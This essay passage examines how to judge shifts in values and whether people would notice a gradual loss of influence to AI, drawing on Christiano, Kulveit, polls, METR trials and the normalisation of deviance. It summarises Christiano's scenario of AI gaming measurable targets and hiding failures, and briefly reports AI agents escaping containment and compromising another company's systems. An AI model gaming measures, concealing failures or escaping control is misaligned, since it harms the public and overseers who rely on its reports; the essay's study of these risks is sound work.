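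Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the problem with such preferences is their hidden cause. The fox could hardly keep thinking the grapes were sour if it knew it thought so only because they were out of reach. A housebound widower who deliberately learns to enjoy a companion's conversation also adapts his preference to what he can have, but he chooses to do so and knows why.

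It is unclear who should decide whether a change in values is a decline. LibreTexts lists three mistakes that the philosopher Serene Khader warns against, and an observer of the contented country could make all of them. Someone with a companion may have no friends nearby, which is a problem with their circumstances and not their mind. They may have knowingly given up some closeness for peace and quiet. Or they may have a good relationship of a kind the observer does not recognise. In *Adaptive preferences*, Khader also warns that describing these preferences as a lack of autonomy encourages others to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. Khader prefers to ask whether a preference is bad for a person's basic well-being. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) goes further and argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and that the person's own assessment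 should separate the good ones from the bad.

Nobody knows how common the problem is. LibreTexts describes a British study by Tania Burchardt in which past disadvantage strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds stayed in full-time education, even among those able to stay. But it also cites David Clark's conclusion that the evidence for adaptation in poor countries is limited and hard to interpret. Complaints can also mislead in the other direction. Elster recalls a wartime study of American soldiers in which men in the services with better chances of promotion were more frustrated about promotion.

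### Standards that belong to neither generation

A third approach is to ask what people would choose if they fully understood both ways of life. This would correct for ignorance, but hardly anyone in the example knows both well. The earlier generation never had good companions, and the later one never had ten hours a week with friends. People who tried both might also choose differently depending on which came first, in which case full information would not lead to a single answer.

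The more a theory idealises people's preferences, the less it reflects what they actually want. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that stricter conditions on which desires count could encourage governments to override people's actual desires.

Another possibility is an objective list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Most such lists include friendship. In *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius says that an ideal friendship requires two people who care about each other for their own sake, which today's chatbots cannot do. She thinks a world in which AI companions replaced human relationships would be a dystopia, however much fun the companions were. On this view, the contented country has declined even though its people believe it hasn't.

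Other philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) also argue that people cannot be friends with an AI agent. Munn and Weijers (2023) find no good objection in principle to such friendships, though they accept that there may be practical reasons to worry if they became widespread. Tiberius's objection is partly about what the technology can do now, so a better AI companion could change the verdict.

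An objective list gives the clearest meaning to a decline that nobody notices, because under it a whole society can be wrong about its own good. It is also the hardest standard to check. A list written in 1800 might have included obedience to one's social superiors, and no record of gains and losses can show which entries on today's lists are wrong.

### Robin Hanson and cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson judges values by whether they help a culture survive and spread, regardless of whether anyone likes them. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he describes a theory in which people inherit norms and values by following a few simple rules about whom to copy. In this theory, most people never check whether a norm works, but natural selection removes harmful norms because the communities that hold them shrink or disappear.

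*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a 2024 talk in which Hanson argued that this process has weakened. In his view, competition between cultures matters more than change within them, but there are far fewer cultures than a few centuries ago, and less war and famine to eliminate the ones that work badly. Norms can therefore drift in harmful directions for a long time.

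People would struggle to notice a decline in their values, because the values they use to judge their culture are drifting with it. Most people also trust the culture they grew up in. In an essay quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson describes loving his own culture deeply and feeling betrayed once the theory of cultural drift had convinced him that it was broken.

By Hanson's standard, the contented country has declined only if companions make its culture less likely to last, for example because people who have them raise fewer children. Researchers could at least measure that. But norms that spread well are not necessarily good. A culture that conquers and enslaves its neighbours may spread widely, and abolition would be a harmful change by Hanson's standard if it had put a country at a disadvantage. The decline of war and famine weakens selection, but it is an improvement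 by almost any other standard.

Hanson is right that a culture cannot preserve any of its values if it dies out. Selection can correct a bad norm, but so can people who see the damage and change course, as Japan's rulers did when they protected their forests.

### Whether people could go back

Another proposal is to ask whether people could still reverse the change if they wanted to, instead of whether life has become better or worse. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests questions of this kind for a world in which AI systems shape what people want: whether people have meaningful options, can refuse or leave, can revise their goals, and have a say in running the systems that affect their choices.

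Elster gives a reason to think this could work. He says adaptive preferences cast doubt on people's welfare and freedom, but not on their power. Someone who can bring about whatever they want has that power regardless of where the want came from.

Two versions of the contented country could have the same hours and the same ratings. In one, the clubs and cafés are still open, people still know how to make friends, and voters could restrict companions if they chose. In the other, the meeting places have closed, few people have ever made a friend without help, and the companies that sell companions can block any new law. Satisfaction surveys would give the same results in both, but people in the second country could no longer go back if they changed their minds.

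Looking only at individuals could easily lead to overestimating that ability. Anyone may be free to switch off a companion, but if nine in ten people spend their evenings with one, a person who switches theirs off will find few people to meet. A better test would be to have a whole town give up companions for a few months and see how many residents find company.

People may also stop wanting to reverse a change while they still can. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that some people who rely heavily on AI will come to experience their dependence as a preference, which it calls preference inversion. This is a theory rather than a finding, but if it is right, a society could keep every legal and practical means of reversing a change and never use them.

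The test is also less neutral than it looks, because researchers can measure whether a change can be reversed without taking sides, but they need values to decide whether reversibility is good. Abolitionists wanted to make the end of slavery permanent, and a country that could easily bring slavery back would be worse off. Reversibility is most valuable where people reasonably disagree about a change, as they do about AI companions, because it lets a later generation correct a mistake.

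### Whether losing influence is bad

Some people doubt that a loss of influence is a decline. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence to AI. In response, Matthew Barnett compared humanity to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost power relative to everyone else, but they did not necessarily live worse, and most other people became better off. Barnett added that AI systems may matter morally, in which case their gains should count too.

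In an earlier comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complained that "disempowerment" is too vague, because it could describe a world in which people receive less than 1 per cent of all income but have a very high standard of living. They might live off their property, as retired people do now, while the law protects them from AI systems far more powerful than they are.

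Barnett is right that relative power and well-being can move in opposite directions. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, a 1 per cent share of it would be ten times today's total. By the values of an aristocrat in 1750, the loss of rank may have been a terrible decline, but few people now would see that as a reason to reverse it.

The comparison gives less reason to expect that people would stay well off. Retired people can rely on the law partly because those who make and enforce it are also human and expect to grow old. Aristocrats lost power to other people, who also needed food, homes and safety. AI systems might share none of these needs, and if they earned better returns on their investments than humans did, the human share of the economy would keep shrinking. One per cent of a vast economy could be ample, but people without influence could do nothing if their share fell to a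 thousandth of that.

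## Would people recognise a gradual loss of influence to AI?

If people could lose the power to protect their share of the economy, they would need to notice the loss as it happened and act before it was complete. Christiano and Kulveit both expect people to lose influence to AI step by step, and both have considered whether people would notice. Neither predicts that the loss will go completely unnoticed.

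### What Christiano and Kulveit expect

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Reducing reported crimes, for example, is easier than preventing crime. Christiano expects AI to make this problem worse, because AI can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the measure. A police force run this way might suppress complaints and hide its failures. For a while people would spot such problems and choose better measures, but eventually the system would become too complex for human reasoning to correct.

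In Christiano's scenario, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many ordinary people would have a vague sense that something was wrong, and some would push for reform without knowing what to change. Intellectual elites would be unsure whether things were going well or badly, because people would be getting richer for a while and the growing influence of AI would look much like corporate lobbying. Christiano also thinks there could be few clear warnings. If people fix every small AI failure quickly, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to act.

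Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice a gradual loss of influence to AI and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". Their main reason is that people could understand what was happening and still fail to coordinate. If a government tries to protect human jobs, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. This allows them to replace more workers and grow richer. A country that holds back can also fall behind countries that do not.

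Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why people might miss the change. One is that economic growth could mask it. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so anyone judging by wages would see only improvement until quite late. The other is that governments and companies have always needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Nobody has seen how these institutions behave without that need, so it is hard to appreciate how much it protects people. The first farmers on Mangareva faced a similar problem because lush plants hid how poor the soil was.

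Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. People can study these countries as a partial example of what they might lose if AI makes governments less dependent on them.

The claims involve different failures of noticing:

| Claim | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| AI improves the figures people rely on without improving what they stand for (Christiano) | People do not perceive the change |
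| Growth masks the shift in economic power (Kulveit and colleagues) | People do not perceive the change |
| Nobody has seen institutions that do not need people (Kulveit and colleagues) | People do not perceive what they are losing |
| Elites cannot tell whether the new situation is bad (Christiano) | People see the change but may accept it as normal |
| Public unease leads to badly aimed reforms (Christiano) | People recognise a problem but do not solve it |
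| Those who hold back fall behind (Christiano; Kulveit and colleagues) | People recognise the problem but do not stop it |

Shifting baselines matter surprisingly little here. Nothing in the table requires anyone to forget the past, and only the uncertainty of elites comes close to creeping normality. Evidence that personal amnesia is rare is therefore only a weak objection to either account.

One of Kulveit's comparisons suggests that people would notice. Many Indigenous cultures in North America now produce more elaborate art and share their knowledge more widely than before, yet they have little influence within modern states. These cultures flourish while their members lack power, but the members are well aware that they lost it.

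### How AI compares with a declining fishery

The cases of fish, weather and forests suggest four conditions that make a loss easy to miss. A gradual loss of influence to AI meets some of them much better than others.

| Condition | Declining fishery | Loss of influence to AI |
|---|---|---|
| The change is slow compared with memory | Often | Not if it happens within a few years |
| New observers replace the old ones | Yes, over a few decades | Only within organisations at first |
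| There is no independent record | Often | True of many of the things that matter most |
| People have little reason to look | True of most people who do not fish | Not true of AI in general, but true of many particular decisions |

Under the lag formula, a change feels larger the faster it happens. Suppose people now make all of 100 decisions themselves, and AI later takes over 60 of them. Suppose also that each year people's sense of what is normal moves a fifth of the way towards current conditions, roughly as it seems to for the weather. If the change takes 50 years, the number of decisions people make never feels more than 6 below normal. If it takes five years, the number feels about 40 below normal by the end, but only about 4 below normal ten years after that. People would therefore have a good chance of objecting to a fast change while it is happening, but a poor one afterwards.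 Nobody has measured how fast people adapt to handing over decisions, so the true figures could be quite different.

AI is changing quickly. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the pace of research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

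Human influence need not change at the same speed as AI use. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI coding tools raised programming productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry over into more software. With AI agents, the delay came from code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. Human reviewers who can hold up a change still have influence over it, but because they are now the bottleneck, firms have a reason to review less.

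Pauly's mechanism depends on new generations of observers replacing old ones, so it can hardly operate in five years. Anyone over about 20 can remember the time before chatbots. Turnover is faster within organisations. If a fifth of a team leaves every year, only a third of the original members remain after five years, and some of the newcomers will never have seen the team decide anything without AI.

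There is no long record from before AI of most of what people would want to know, such as how carefully officials check advice. Some newer records exist only inside companies. METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, but Lorica notes that the company redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative.

Unlike the slow disappearance of a fish, AI is constantly in the news, which gives people a reason to look for changes. But attention may not be enough if they do not know where to look, as with the slowly changing photographs. Someone could follow the news about every new AI model and never learn that the loan officer at their bank now approves whatever the software recommends.

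### Signs that people are noticing

Americans have noticed that AI is changing fast. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans.

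Other pollsters get similar answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent held that view in February, and a YouGov poll (2026) found that 71 per cent did in May. The questions differed, so these figures do not show a trend. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. If people were adjusting to each step as it came, fewer should have been surprised by the pace.

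Pew has asked one question repeatedly since 2021, which makes it more useful for tracking change. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of people who feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
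| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |
| **All adults** | **37%** | **52%** | **52%** |

The figure for all adults was 38 per cent in December 2022, and almost all of the rise came between then and 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only weeks before the 2022 survey. The overall figure has barely moved since 2023, even though AI has improved enormously and, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), many more people use chatbots.

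This flat line is hard to interpret, as was the one for ratings of other people's honesty. People may have formed a settled opinion of AI in 2023 and kept it. Or they may compare each year's AI with the previous year's, in which case a steady advance would produce the same level of concern every year. The question's wording allows for the second explanation, because someone who has got used to earlier AI can still be concerned about an increase.

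The figures for young adults count against a simple version of generational amnesia. If growing up with a technology made it seem normal, the youngest group should be getting less concerned, but its concern has risen by 24 points. This is only an early test, because everyone in that group was at least 14 when ChatGPT appeared and remembers life without it. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern has fallen by 12 points since 2023, which looks more like adaptation, though no other age group over 30 shows much of a fall.

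None of these questions is about whether people have lost influence. Many concerned people may be thinking of their jobs, since 71 per cent of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. *Pew research Americans want AI out of their personal lives* describes a survey that is closer to the subject, in which 57 per cent said they had little or no control over the use of AI in their lives and 61 per cent wanted more control. But without an earlier survey, there is no way to tell whether people think they have lost control or never had it.

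Some researchers think the unease goes deeper than opinions about jobs or speed. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) describe a disorientation in which people become less sure what counts as a mind or whom to believe. They think news and conversation about AI can cause this even in people who never use it. This resembles the vague sense of something wrong in Christiano's scenario, but the paper is theoretical and does not measure how many people feel this way.

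The same paper also observes that many people no longer find long, emotionally compelling conversations with a machine remarkable. Both observations could be true, since people can get used to talking to a chatbot without deciding what it is. Pollak and colleagues hypothesise that older people find it more unsettling to change their minds about this because they grew up with a firmer distinction between persons and machines. If so, the unease could fade as younger generations replace older ones, whether or not anyone has answered the questions behind it.

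### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can pay close attention to AI and still be wrong about how it affects them. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. As quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task.

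*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Yet they thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, an error of roughly 40 percentage points.

The developers mistook a slowdown for a speed-up even though they worked both with and without AI during the same few months, which gave them a much better comparison than most workers ever get. Their mistake was therefore not a failure of long-term memory. But the trial was small and covered a single kind of work. It also tested whether people could judge their speed rather than their influence.

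METR's later results make its first trial, from early 2025, a poor guide to what AI does now. A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4 per cent less for the 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect. Becker and colleagues think the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Developers were wrong to believe that AI made them faster in early 2025, but that belief was probably correct by early 2026.

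The difficulty of running the second trial shows how a baseline can be lost. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If nobody is willing to work without AI, researchers can no longer measwhat people achieve without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by comparing two AI models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a sensible way to measure progress between models, but the pilot had no group working without AI. If researchers come to rely on such comparisons, their baseline will change with each new model, much as climate normals are updated every ten years.

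METR also surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast (METR, 2026). Looking back, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025, in the middle of the period when the first trial found a slowdown. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the survey figure measures value rather than speed and the respondents were different people. METR notes that the 1.3 matches what people reported in 2025, so there is no sign that these workers had revised their memories, and if they were wrong about 2025, they had probably been wrong at the time.

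METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they adjusted their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, although they may have overcorrected or done different kinds of work. If METR's explanation is right, a good record can improve people's judgement of their own experience. That would be more encouraging than the experiments with biased writing assistants, in which warnings made no difference.

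### Getting used to warning signs

A group of experts can also see a problem clearly and come to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, but each time a shuttle returned safely, the erosion seemed more acceptable. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers argued against flying in the cold. Launches previously had to be proven safe, but by then the engineers had to prove that this one was unsafe, and managers overruled them.

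A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each launch has a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there is still a 38 per cent chance that 24 launches in a row will succeed (0.96^24).

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the companies developing AI are at risk of the same process. They identify four causes, which they also find in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes:

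- Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Every model released without disaster seems to show that the next will be safe.
- Warnings do not reach the people who make decisions.
- Overseers come to depend on the companies they oversee.

The shuttle case shows that creeping normality does not need decades or a new generation, since it took only a few years and involved many of the same people throughout. It happened even though the engineers had documented the erosion. The same could happen wherever people hand decisions to AI. A bank whose software has approved loans for a year without trouble will find it easier to drop the human check, even if everyone there remembers that the check existed.

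The evidence that AI companies are already going through this is much weaker. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them well, and they accept that these cases can't show how often similar pressures end in failure. Many organisations face competition and have imperfect oversight without having a disaster. They also concede that "consistency is not proof", since a company that loosens a safety policy may have learned that the old one was badly designed.

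Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell these explanations apart. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about safety. If they are normalising risk, their policies should become more permissive over time, and the changes should follow competitors' moves. Researchers could check this using policies that companies have already published, but Barkett and colleagues leave that work to others.

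AI developers also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. In August 2026 OpenAI published a report on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's systems. The theory of normalisation concerns what happens after people notice such incidents, and in particular whether a second or third escape would still delay a release.

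### The best case on each side

The main reason to think people would notice is that the change could be fast. If AI takes over much of the economy within a few years, nearly every adult will remember what came before. Many people would lose influence by losing their jobs, and the panel studies of life satisfaction show that people do not simply get used to unemployment. The public is already wary of AI, and researchers have described the danger in advance, which nobody did for the people of Easter Island. These are good reasons to doubt that people could end up in a world run by AI without noticing that anything had changed.

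The case that people would not notice is stronger for particular decisions. Elections, courts and company boards could continue, and incomes could rise, while the people in these institutions relied more and more on AI advice. Each step might be a real improvement, as when software catches errors that a tired official would miss. The officials might sincerely believe that they were still deciding, though the METR trial gives some reason to doubt such impressions. Anyone who wanted to check might need AI, because the work had become too complex to review by hand.

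The two cases are compatible, since people might see clearly that AI was becoming more important while misjudging which decisions they still controlled. They would then resemble the public Christiano describes, uneasy but unsure what to change. Even if people understood what was happening, they would still have to act on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of adults said they could trust neither party to handle AI well.

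### Why silence is not evidence of hidden drift

We should expect people not to complain if they are losing influence to AI without noticing, or if they aren't losing influence at all, so we can't use a lack of complaints to tell which is happening.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that people are losing influence, and that the chance of widespread complaints is 30 per cent if they are and 10 per cent if they are not. Hearing complaints should raise their estimate of a loss from 50 to 75 per cent. Hearing none should lower it to 44 per cent, so in this example silence is weak evidence against a loss.

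They could instead suppose that AI soothes or distracts people, making complaints less likely if influence is being lost (say 5 per cent) than if it isn't (10 per cent). Silence would then raise their estimate that influence is being lost, but only to 51 per cent, while complaints would lower it to 33 per cent. Either view is coherent, but nobody can count both complaints and silence as support for the same theory. Christiano's account predicts some public unease, so complete calm would count against it.

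The public does complain about AI, but these complaints are not strong evidence that people are losing influence. For 70 years, most Americans polled have said that morality is declining, apparently whether or not it was. People who expect things to get worse might likewise say that their influence over AI is declining.

The theory that people lose influence to AI without noticing needs to make predictions that records could prove wrong. For example, a bank could ask its loan officers how often they overrule the software, then compare their answers with its logs. If the logs show one case in 50 but the officers guess one in five, they have not noticed how little they now decide. If they give the right figure and think it is fine, they may have come to accept it as normal, or the software may be good. To find out which, the bank could slip applications with known errors into the queue and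 count how many the officers catch.
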